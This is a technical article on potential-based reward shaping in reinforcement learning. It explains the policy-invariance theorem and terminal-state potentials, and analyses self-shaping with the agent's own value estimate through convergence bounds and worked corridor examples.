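# Reward shaping with the agent's own value estimate as the potential

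## Reward shaping, potentials and bootstrapped values

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer adds an extra reward to the one that defines the task, so that the agent gets feedback sooner. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s of the environment, and the extra reward for each move is the discounted increase in Φ. Designers have usually written the potential before training, using what they know about the task. Some recent methods don't need that knowledge because they use the agent's current estimate of how much reward it can still expect from each state, which it computes anyway. This potential changes as the agent learns, whereas the classical guarantee for shaping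 assumes a fixed one.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each move, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discounted return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less.

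The state value V(s) of a policy is the return it can expect from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. V* and Q* denote these values for an optimal policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each action to the values one step later (E stands for the average over possible next states):

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ' Q*(s',a') ]

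Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these definitions with a column of three cells. The agent can move up or down. An exit above the top cell gives a reward of 0, and a goal below the bottom cell gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 1 for the bottom cell, 0.9 for the middle cell and 0.81 for the top cell. In the middle cell, going down is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.729, because the agent would have to come back.

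The difference between those last two numbers affects behaviour more than their size does. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), compares the value of an action with the value of its state. Under optimal values it is zero for the best action and negative for the others, so going up from the middle cell has an advantage of −0.171. For a fixed policy, the comparison is with that policy's average, and an advantage can be positive. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which is 0.171 in this cell.

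### Learning from estimates

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning, the method on which most of the theory in this area rests, begins with a table of guesses and revises one entry after each move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the revision. The bracket is a temporal-difference (TD) error, the mismatch between an estimate and its revision one step later. For state values, the TD error is r + γV(s') − V(s). The procedure bootstraps, because the target of the update, r + γ maxₐ' Q(s',a'), itself contains an estimate. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls the standard result that Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any initial table if the learning rate shrinks suitably. That result also requires the agent to keep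 trying every action in every state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the Q-values and training reduces the squared TD error.

While it learns, the agent needs a rule that turns Q-values into actions. A greedy rule takes the action with the highest value. An ε-greedy rule does the same except on a small fraction ε of moves, which it makes at random. A softmax rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. All three are advantage-based policies, meaning they depend only on differences between Q-values within a state, so adding 5 to every Q-value in a state does not change the agent's behavior.

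### Sparse rewards and careless bonuses

Many tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds. In the three-cell column, suppose the table starts at zero, α = 0.1 and each run begins in the top cell. Until the agent first reaches the goal by chance, every TD error is zero and the table can't guide its choices. The first success raises one entry, for going down from the bottom cell, to 0.1. If the agent then walks straight to the goal on each run, the second success raises the entry for the middle cell to 0.009, and the third raises the entry for the top cell to 0.00081. In a column of fifty cells, the same one-step update would need fifty successes to change any entry for the starting cell.

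A bonus for progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a cycling agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

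Klassen illustrates the fault with an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and every step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then yield 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that does not discount can keep gaining reward forever by repeating them. Subtracting the 3 when the agent steps back fixes this, because the round trip then yields −2, the same as without the bonus.

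### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this repair its general form. The designer picks any function Φ over states and adds to the reward of each move from s to s' the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

They proved that the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original, a property known as policy invariance. They also proved a converse, that any other added reward that depends on the transition may make a suboptimal policy look optimal without further assumptions about the MDP.

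The reason is a telescoping sum. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero and −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank.

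The three-cell column shows the cancellation in numbers. Give the top, middle and bottom cells potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and give both ends zero. From the top cell, three quite different routes collect these shaping rewards:

| Route | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Down, down, down to the goal | 0.8, 0.7, −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Straight up to the exit | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Down, back up, then up to the exit | 0.8, −1.1, −1.0 | −1.0 |

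The first step towards the goal earns a reward of 0.8 immediately, before the agent has ever seen the goal, but shaping gives no route an advantage in total return. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still give a positive reward. Looping cannot increase the total return, however, because the shaping terms telescope.

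A second proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, shows what happens to the values. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ'( Q*(s',a') − Φ(s') ) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as the unknown. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s), and its optimal state values are V*(s) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so advantages and action gaps don't change, and an advantage-based policy acts identically on either set of final values. The same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, so a suboptimal policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in both tasks.

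Both proofs use the same function Φ at every step, because the potential the agent gains on reaching s₁ has to equal the potential it gives up on leaving. A static potential, one fixed before learning, always meets this condition. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that the agent finds that policy quickly. A badly chosen potential can slow learning.

### Why terminal states need zero potential

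Most practical tasks are episodic, meaning that a run stops at a goal, a failure or a time limit. The last term of the sum, γⁿΦ(sₙ), then no longer shrinks to zero. Since the agent's actions determine where the run ends, this term can make one ending more rewarding than another. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, so the potential added by the final transition is never subtracted.

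Grześ gives an example of how an agent can learn to prefer the worse of two terminal states when their potentials are nonzero. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0, so the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. With γ = 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the first. The same happens for every γ above 10/99, roughly 0.1.

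Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the final move to zero. He rejects this because the sum then ends in γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁), so the same distortion reappears one state earlier. The solution is to set the potential itself to zero wherever a run stops. The shaping reward of the final move is then −Φ(sₙ₋₁), which cancels that term once discounted, as the −3.0 does in the first row of the table. This applies to the final state of each run, including a run cut off by a time limit. If another run passes through the same state and continues, the state can keep its ordinary potential in that run.

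A designer can set a hand-written potential to zero at the goal, but a learned potential may not be zero there, and Bahrpeyma stresses that the designer must impose the condition explicitly. A neural network outputs a number even for terminal states, and the usual Q-learning code masks only the bootstrapped term γ maxₐ' Q(s',a') at the end of an episode. The shaping term needs the same mask. Even small errors can do harm. If a learned potential is 1 at the upper exit of the three-cell column and 0 at the goal, leaving by the exit adds 0.9 to the return from the top cell, which is more than the 0.81 that the goal is worth from there.

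### Potentials that the agent learns

The theorem holds for any potential, so it can't be used to choose one. Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function V* as a good choice, but an agent that already had V* would not need to learn. Two designs use an estimate instead.

The first design uses the agent's own current value estimate as the potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ(s) = η maxₐ Q(s,a), where Q is the table or network that the agent is training and η, the shape-scale, sets the strength of the shaping. They call the method BSRS; a plainer name is self-shaping. It needs no knowledge of the task and no additional samples.

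In the second design, the agent trains an additional value function alongside the one that selects its actions, and this additional function supplies the potential. The case for this design depends on the additional function learning faster than the other from the same rewards. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) argues that the faster function could then speed up the slower one's learning. A function that groups many states together might learn faster because a single reward informs its estimate for the whole group.

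Either way, the designer has replaced a fixed potential with one that changes as the agent learns. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an extension of the 1999 theorem to potentials that change over time, though Bahrpeyma cautions that a potential built from the learner's own estimates is not automatically covered by the guarantee.

Even when shaping preserves the optimal policy, a moving potential may or may not help the agent reach it sooner. A self-derived potential gives the agent no new information about the task, so any gain in speed has to come from how it changes the updates. It also creates a feedback loop, since the estimate enters the reward from which the agent computes its next estimate, and this loop can converge or diverge depending on η and γ. The effect on exploration is also unclear at first, because an advantage-based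 policy ignores anything that shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. Self-shaping might also be redundant. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping with a fixed potential produces the same updates as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values and leaving the rewards unchanged. If that held for a moving potential too, self-shaping would be equivalent to choosing different initial values.

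## Why the optimal value function is called the ideal potential

Ng and colleagues suggested V* as the potential because the optimal state values of the shaped task are then zero everywhere, and the agent only has to learn the Q-values that are not zero. Klassen describes their test on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempted step towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, so they estimated V* as minus the Manhattan distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Adamczyk and colleagues report that shaping with potentials of this kind made training in grid worlds much more efficient.

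Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) ask in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* why the remaining Q-values should be easier to learn, since the agent cannot know in advance which ones are zero. They are easier to learn because using V* as the potential changes the reward for each move.

### Rewards that equal the advantage

Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every optimal value in state s. With Φ = V*, this gives

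shaped V*(s) = V*(s) − V*(s) = 0

shaped Q*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A(s,a)

The average shaped reward for a single move is

E[ r + γV*(s') − V*(s) ] = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A(s,a)

because E[r + γV*(s')] is Q*(s,a) by definition. The reward for a move and its long-run value are now the same number. In the original task, the cost of a mistake may show up many steps later, as a goal reached late or not at all. In the shaped task, the agent pays the whole cost at once. As Zou and colleagues put it, the best actions earn zero on average and all others earn less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally.

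The optimal value function V* is the only potential for which the best action in every state has an average shaped reward of zero. This condition is maxₐ E[r + γΦ(s')] = Φ(s), the Bellman equation whose only solution is V*. Many other potentials also let an agent act well by looking one step ahead, because the best action only needs a higher average shaped reward than the others.

Zou and colleagues call V* "optimal for credit assignment and learning efficiency". Their proof shows the signs of the rewards but does not compare how many moves an agent needs under V* and under other potentials.

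### A corridor with four states

A corridor has states 1 to 4 and a goal beyond state 4. The agent starts in state 1 and can move forward or back, but moving back from state 1 leaves it there. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, so the goal has a potential of zero. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| State | V* | Q* forward | Q* back | Shaped reward forward | Shaped reward back |
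|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.19 |

Stepping back from state 2 to state 1, for example, earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154, which is also the difference between the two Q-values in that row. The last step to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the agent never receives a positive reward.

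If a Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.1, its entries for moving forward are already correct, so their TD errors are zero from the start. The first time the agent steps back from state 2, the entry for that move drops to −0.0154, which is far from its final value but enough for a greedy agent to prefer moving forward from then on. An agent that breaks ties at random therefore steps back at most once from each state, and it reaches the goal on its first run within 11 steps.

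Without shaping, the same agent wanders at random until it first finds the goal, which takes 20 steps on average. The difference grows with the corridor's length. With fifty states, the shaped agent needs at most 149 steps for its first run, while the unshaped agent needs 2,550 on average.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent would make the same choices with the original rewards if every Q-value in state s started at V*(s). The gain here also depends on the shaped agent's Q-values starting at zero.

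Random transitions make the shaped reward noisy. Suppose the only action in a state gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original state is worth 0.45, so the shaped reward is +0.45 half of the time and −0.45 the other half. The average is zero, as it should be, but an agent has to try the action many times to learn this.

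### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward horizon, a measure of how long an agent waits for useful feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if, from any state on the optimal policy's path, the agent can find the best first action by considering only the next H steps, with at most a small chance of failure. They also require the variation in returns to be limited relative to the gap between the best policy and its competitors.

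The unshaped corridor has a reward horizon of 4, because from state 1 every shorter plan yields no reward. With V* as the potential, the horizon is 1. A planner in state 1 must compare 16 sequences of four moves in the original task, but only two single moves in the shaped one. In a noisy task, V* still removes the delay, but the agent may need many samples to tell two actions apart.

Laud and DeJong bounded the number of episodes needed by an algorithm that tries every plan of length H from each state it needs to learn. The bound grows exponentially with H. It also depends on how many states a near-optimal policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states, so a shorter horizon can greatly reduce the experience needed even in a very large task.

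They then tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping reward that had worked well before and varied only how often the agent received it, giving the average at the end of each interval. With feedback after every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It needed 2,700 episodes with feedback every five actions, 4,500 with feedback every fifteen, and 7,000 with no shaping. The shaping reward was not derived from V*, so the experiment is stronger evidence for prompt feedback than for V* in particular. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) also reports faster learning with a shorter horizon in a gridworld with random transitions.

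Littman and co-authors (2022) later recommended rewards that give a short horizon and large action gaps. A static potential can help only with the horizon, because it leaves every action gap unchanged.

### How much an error in the potential can cost

An agent will at best have an approximation of V*. Suppose Φ(s) is within ε of V*(s) in every state, and the agent always takes the action with the highest expected shaped reward. The term −Φ(s) is the same for all actions, so the agent is choosing the highest E[r + γΦ(s')]. Call the action it chooses a and the best action b. Replacing V* by Φ changes the score of each action by at most γε, so

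Q*(s,a) ≥ E[ r + γΦ(s') | a ] − γε ≥ E[ r + γΦ(s') | b ] − γε ≥ Q*(s,b) − 2γε

The middle step holds because the agent preferred a. Each choice therefore loses at most 2γε in value. The total loss of a policy is the discounted sum of what its choices lose, which gives

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2γε + γ·2γε + γ²·2γε + … = 2γε / (1 − γ)

The bound is 18ε for γ = 0.9 and 198ε for γ = 0.99. If the most an agent can earn is 1, it guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 0.056 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

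The worst case can occur. Suppose an agent is in a room where each step it stays gives a reward of −0.18. It can also leave, with reward 0, for a second room where it remains forever and every reward is 0. The optimal value of both rooms is 0, since the best policy leaves at once. If the potential is 0.1 in the first room and −0.1 in the second, then ε = 0.1, and with γ = 0.9 staying and leaving both score −0.09. An agent that always breaks this tie by staying loses 0.18/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8, which is exactly 18ε.

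Small errors can also be harmless. Any action the agent chooses is within 2γε of the best, so if every action gap is larger than that, the agent always chooses correctly. The smallest gap in the corridor is 0.073, in state 1, so the agent always chooses correctly there with any potential within 0.04 of V*.

A half-trained value estimate rarely comes that close. After one success in the unshaped corridor, the estimates for the four states are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The largest error is 0.9, which gives a bound of 16.2, although an agent starting in state 1 can lose at most 0.729. As a potential, this estimate favours moving forward from state 3 but gives no guidance in states 1 and 2, so it helps the agent only near the goal, where it has already learned something.

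The size of the error alone is a poor guide to how well the agent will act. A potential of half V* is off by up to 0.5, yet an agent that uses it to look one step ahead still moves forward in every state. Uneven errors are more harmful. If the agent has learned that a side room is worth 0.5 but still estimates 0 for a corridor state worth 0.81, looking one step ahead leads it into the side room, and it loses 0.9 × (0.81 − 0.5) = 0.279.

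These losses apply to an agent that relies on the potential to account for all rewards beyond the next step. If the agent keeps the full discount factor, a poor static potential only slows learning.

### Shortening the agent's horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most learning algorithms would not exploit a perfect potential. Shaping with V* makes it safe to look only one step ahead, but the algorithm isn't given this information, so it keeps its discount factor and continues to explore as if the consequences of each move were still far away.

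The corridor agent did not have this problem because its zeros happened to be the correct future values. A neural network starts with arbitrary outputs. If its output for state 1 happens to be 0.2 higher than for state 3, the bootstrapped term favours stepping back from state 2 by 0.18, which outweighs the penalty of 0.154.

Their method, HuRL, lowers the discount factor as well. It takes a guess at V*, called a heuristic h, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1, and trains the agent with

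reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

discount factor: λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original task, and at λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead. In between, part of the future value comes from the heuristic and the rest from the agent's own estimates. With h = V* and λ = 0.5, moving forward from state 2 of the corridor gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 and a discounted future value of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The total is 0.81, as in the original task, even though the discount factor is 0.45 instead of 0.9. HuRL starts with a low λ and raises it during training, so the agent relies less on the heuristic as it gains experience.

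Cheng and colleagues split the loss of the resulting policy into two parts. The regret comes from solving the modified task imperfectly, and a lower λ makes it easier to reduce with limited experience. The bias comes from errors in the heuristic. If h is within ε of V*, after the best constant shift, the bias is at most

(1 − λγ)² ε / (1 − γ)²

At λ = 0 this bound is 100ε for γ = 0.9 and 10,000ε for γ = 0.99, much weaker than the 18ε and 198ε derived above for the same one-step agent. At λ = 1 the formula still gives ε, even though the agent is then solving the original task and has no bias. The formula shows how the danger falls as λ rises, but it overstates the size of that danger.

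Their other results depend less on the largest error. They call a heuristic improvable if looking one step ahead never lowers it, which means maxₐ E[r + γh(s')] ≥ h(s) in every state. Such a heuristic never exceeds the optimal value of the modified task, and its bias then depends only on how far it underestimates V* along the optimal policy's path. Cautious estimates from recorded data can satisfy this condition, and so can the value function of any policy, even a bad one. In a ten-state chain, the value function of a random policy, which rose and fell along the chain as V* does, led HuRL to the optimal policy at λ = 0.5. The value function of a short-sighted policy did not, although that policy earned more from the starting state.

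Cheng and colleagues also tested HuRL on simulated robots, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. In a reaching task with sparse rewards, the heuristic was a hand-written distance to the target. In four locomotion tasks, it was a network fitted to returns in previously recorded data. Over 30 random seeds, HuRL generally learned faster than SAC, though the gain was minor in one task and the agent may have settled on a worse solution in another. When the same heuristics were used as ordinary potentials, SAC performed worse than it did without shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the changed scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and to the horizon, which ordinary shaping does not shorten. They support the second explanation with a test on the hopping robot, where performance fell when λ rose above 0.98.

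### Ruling out parts of the task

A rough estimate of V* can also reduce the experience an agent needs by indicating where it need not explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* for tasks with finitely many states, a fixed number of steps H, and rewards between 0 and 1. They assume the agent has a function Ṽ and a factor β ≥ 1 such that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s.

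The analysis uses a modified version of UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates transition probabilities from counts and plans with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The modified version scales the bonus by Ṽ and caps value estimates at βṼ. It adds no potential-based reward, so the results are about using approximate values in general.

Suppose a state is worth 0.9 and a door leads from it to a room where Ṽ is 0.6, with no reward for going through. If β is 1, the room can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent soon stops trying the door and never explores what is behind it. Raising β to 2 raises that limit to 1.2, so the agent cannot rule the room out.

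Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on the regret, here the total reward lost over T runs compared with the optimal policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its leading term is

H · β · max Ṽ · √( n · |A| · T )

where |A| is the number of actions and n is the number of states that the ceiling does not rule out. The remaining terms grow only logarithmically with T. Ruling out half of the states cuts the leading term by about 29 percent, and a lower ceiling cuts it further.

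Their simulations are consistent with this. They made Ṽ by multiplying V* in each state by a random factor within a range set by β. The gain was large in a corridor where the agent starts in the middle and one side is useless, and much smaller in a corridor with only one way to go. Values of 1.2 and 1.5 for β gave similar results, but very large values slowed learning.

An agent's own early estimate does not meet the assumption. If the estimate is zero in a state whose optimal value is positive, multiplying it by any β still gives zero, which is too low to be an upper bound. A table of zeros meets Cheng and colleagues' condition when rewards are never negative, but contains no information. In their locomotion tests, a heuristic of zero with a rising λ gave no improvement over SAC with the same initial training on recorded data.

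### Where V* could come from

Adamczyk and colleagues call the use of V* circular. This objection is strongest when there is only one task and no earlier data. An agent given V* from elsewhere still has something to learn, because V* does not tell it what to do unless it also knows where its actions lead. Shaping lets the agent learn quickly.

To get V* from related tasks, Zou and colleagues train one network across many versions of a task, such as balancing poles of different lengths or crossing different mazes, and use its state values as the potential in a new version. New agents learned faster with this potential than without it, even when they had continuous actions and the training tasks had only two possible actions.

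With a single task and no such source, self-shaping has to use the agent's own estimate, which is least accurate at the start of training, when HuRL would rely on a heuristic most. The self-shaping potential also settles at only a fraction of V*.

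## What the update does when the potential is the agent's own value estimate

The fraction of V* at which the potential settles follows from the update rule. Setting Φ(s) = ηV(s), with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a), makes the shaping reward γηV(s') − ηV(s). The agent adds this to the ordinary Q-learning target r + γV(s'), so the new target is

r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s)

A positive η gives more weight to the estimate for the next state and subtracts η times the estimate for the current one. Suppose the agent in the four-state corridor estimates 0.2 for state 2 and 0.4 for state 3. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, moving forward from state 2 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16, which raises the target from 0.36 to 0.52. On the move that ends a run, V(s') is zero, so the target is r − ηV(s).

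### When repeated updates converge

Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for full sweeps, in which the agent knows the transition probabilities and replaces every Q-value with its average target at once. Take any two tables of Q-values and let d be the largest difference between matching entries. Their state values differ by at most d, because a maximum over actions cannot change by more than the entry that changes most. After one sweep, the term −ηV(s) contributes at most |η|d to the new difference, and the term γ(1 + η)V(s') contributes at most γ|1 + η|d. The tables now differ by at most

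( |η| + γ|1 + η| ) · d

If the bracket is below 1, each sweep brings any two tables closer together. Such a sweep is a contraction, and repeating it leads from any starting table to the one table that a further sweep leaves unchanged. For positive η the bracket equals γ + η(1 + γ), which is below 1 when η is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For η between −1 and 0 it equals γ + |η|(1 − γ), which is always below 1. The proof therefore covers

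−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The upper limit is 0.111 for γ = 0.8 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. In their Atari tests, Adamczyk and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and positive values of η from 0.5 to 10, so even the smallest was about 100 times the limit. The lower limit exists because at η = −1 the target is r + V(s), so the estimate for a state grows with every reward the agent collects there and never converges.

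The bracket equals γ at η = 0 and is larger for every other η in the range, so the proof gives no reason to expect faster convergence.

A small example, not from their paper, shows that the upper limit cannot be raised for full sweeps in general. Two states lead to each other, with no reward and no choice of action, and the estimates start at 1 and −1. After one sweep, the first estimate is −γ(1 + η) − η and the second is its negative. With γ = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the absolute value of both falls from 1 to 0.98. With η = 0.2, it rises to 1.16 and keeps growing with every sweep.

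### Where the values settle

At the table that a sweep leaves unchanged, each Q-value equals its own target. Taking the best action on both sides and moving ηV(s) to the left gives

(1 + η)V(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γ(1 + η)V(s') ]

This is the Bellman equation of the original task with (1 + η)V as the unknown. Its only solution is V*, so (1 + η)V = V*. Writing κ for η/(1 + η), the proof by Adamczyk and colleagues leads to

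V = V*/(1 + η) = (1 − κ)V*

Q = Q* − κV*

Φ = κV*

The state value and the potential add up to V*. At η = 1, each is half of V*. The potential is two thirds of V* at η = 2 and ten elevenths at η = 10. It does not equal V* at any finite η, because it is η times the agent's value estimate for the shaped task. If the potential were V*, that estimate would be zero in every state, and so would the potential.

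In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the values settle as follows. The V column also gives the potential, since the two are equal when η = 1.

| State | V* | V | Q forward | Q back | Shaped reward forward | Shaped reward back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.292 | 0 | −0.036 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.251 | 0 | −0.077 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.279 | 0 | −0.086 |
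| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | −0.095 |

The agent still prefers to move forward everywhere, and the action gap in state 2 is still 0.154. The immediate penalty for stepping back is half of what it was with V* as the potential, and half of the reward for reaching the goal remains. Substituting Φ = κV* into the average shaped reward gives the general rule:

(1 − κ) E[r] + κ A(s,a)

The final reward signal is a blend of the original reward and the advantage. A larger η gives more weight to the advantage, the part that gives the agent immediate feedback on mistakes. But the agent receives this signal only after it has learned the values, so the blend cannot explain faster learning at the start.

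The fixed-point equation has the same solution for every η above −1, including values far beyond the proven range. Whether the updates reach that solution depends on how much each one changes the estimate.

### A larger learning rate and a smaller reward

TD(0) is the simplest method for learning the state values of a given policy. It changes V(s) by α times the TD error. With self-shaping, the update is

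V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s) − V(s) ]

The last two terms add up to −(1 + η)V(s), so 1 + η can move outside the bracket if r is divided by it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s) ]

This update is ordinary TD(0) with a learning rate of α(1 + η) and a reward of r/(1 + η), an equivalence that Adamczyk and colleagues state as a proposition. If both value tables start at zero, the self-shaped estimates are always 1/(1 + η) times those of an ordinary learner with learning rate α(1 + η) and the original rewards. Dividing every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are best, so self-shaping can change the speed of TD(0) learning only through the learning rate.

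A simple example is the last state before a goal, where the only action earns 1 and ends the run, with η = 1 and an initial estimate of 0. With a learning rate of 1, the first update sets the estimate to 1. The state's potential is now also 1, so the next shaped reward is 1 − 1 = 0, and the estimate returns to 0. The shaped reward is then 1 again, so the estimate alternates between 1 and 0 forever. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update moves the estimate to 0.5. The next shaped reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the estimate, so the estimate stops changing after one update.

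With a learning rate of 0.1, the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244. An ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.2 gets exactly twice these values: 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. Each update multiplies the remaining error by 0.8 in both cases. In general, the factor is 1 − α(1 + η), so the estimate in this state converges whenever α(1 + η) is below 2. This means η must be below 1 when the learning rate is 1, and below 19 when it is 0.1.

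Most states are harder than this one because their targets contain other estimates. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2019), in *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration*, analysed full sweeps that move every estimate by a chosen multiple of the distance to its target. They proved convergence when this multiple is between 0 and 2/(1 + γ). Multiplying the self-shaped estimates by 1 + η turns the update into theirs, with α(1 + η) as the multiple. This gives a limit that depends on the learning rate:

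η < 2/( α(1 + γ) ) − 1

At α = 1 this is the limit (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) from the contraction proof. With γ = 0.99, the limit on η rises to about 9 at α = 0.1 and about 99 at α = 0.01. A small learning rate allows a large η because each update moves only part of the way to the target, so the subtracted potential does not make the estimate overshoot its final value. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero in the usual way, α(1 + η) eventually falls below any positive bound, and tabular TD(0) converges for every η above −1.

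The same relation makes experiments with self-shaping hard to interpret. Raising η while keeping α fixed also raises the effective learning rate. If the unshaped baseline learns too slowly because its α is too low, η = 1 will look useful even though doubling α would have done the same. A fair comparison therefore tunes the baseline's learning rate separately. Adamczyk and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.0001 for all values of η in their Atari tests. The tabular algebra does not hold exactly for neural networks, and some optimisers normalise the size of their steps, which would undo part of the rescaling, but the learning rate could still explain some of the gain.

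A larger effective learning rate makes the value estimate noisier when rewards are random. Suppose the last action before the goal earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. After many updates at α = 0.1, an ordinary estimate varies around its average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.23. With η = 1 and the same α, the standard deviation is 0.33 times the estimate's average.

Self-shaping also does not make rewards reach distant states in fewer updates. In the three-cell column with α = 0.1, setting η = 1 raises the first nonzero entry from 0.009 to 0.018 for the middle cell and from 0.00081 to 0.00324 for the top cell. But each success still extends the nonzero estimates by only one cell.

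Goyal and Grand-Clement proved a related result for full sweeps. In their example, n states form a chain that leads to a single rewarding state. Any method that starts at zero and combines only earlier estimates and their Bellman targets has an error of at least γᵏ/(1 + γ) after k sweeps, for every k below n. Self-shaping is such a method, so no choice of η avoids the delay.

### Q-learning and the gaps between actions

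For Q-learning the two estimates in the update no longer merge, because the target subtracts ηV(s) while the entry under revision is Q(s,a). The same rearrangement leaves an extra term. With V(s) as the value of the best action, the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − Q(s,a) − κ( V(s) − Q(s,a) ) ]

The first three terms in the bracket are the ordinary TD error with smaller rewards. The last term is zero for the greedy action, so that action's entry follows the TD(0) rule with a learning rate of α(1 + η). For any other action, the last term lowers the entry in proportion to how far it is below the greedy action's entry.

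Self-shaping therefore corrects the greedy entry faster than the others. If V(s) and the values of the next states have settled, each update multiplies the error in the greedy entry by 1 − α(1 + η) and the error in any other entry by 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, these factors are 0.8 and 0.9. The agent learns the value of a state faster but still learns the difference between two actions at the old rate, although the targets for that difference may settle sooner. Doubling α in an ordinary learner speeds up both.

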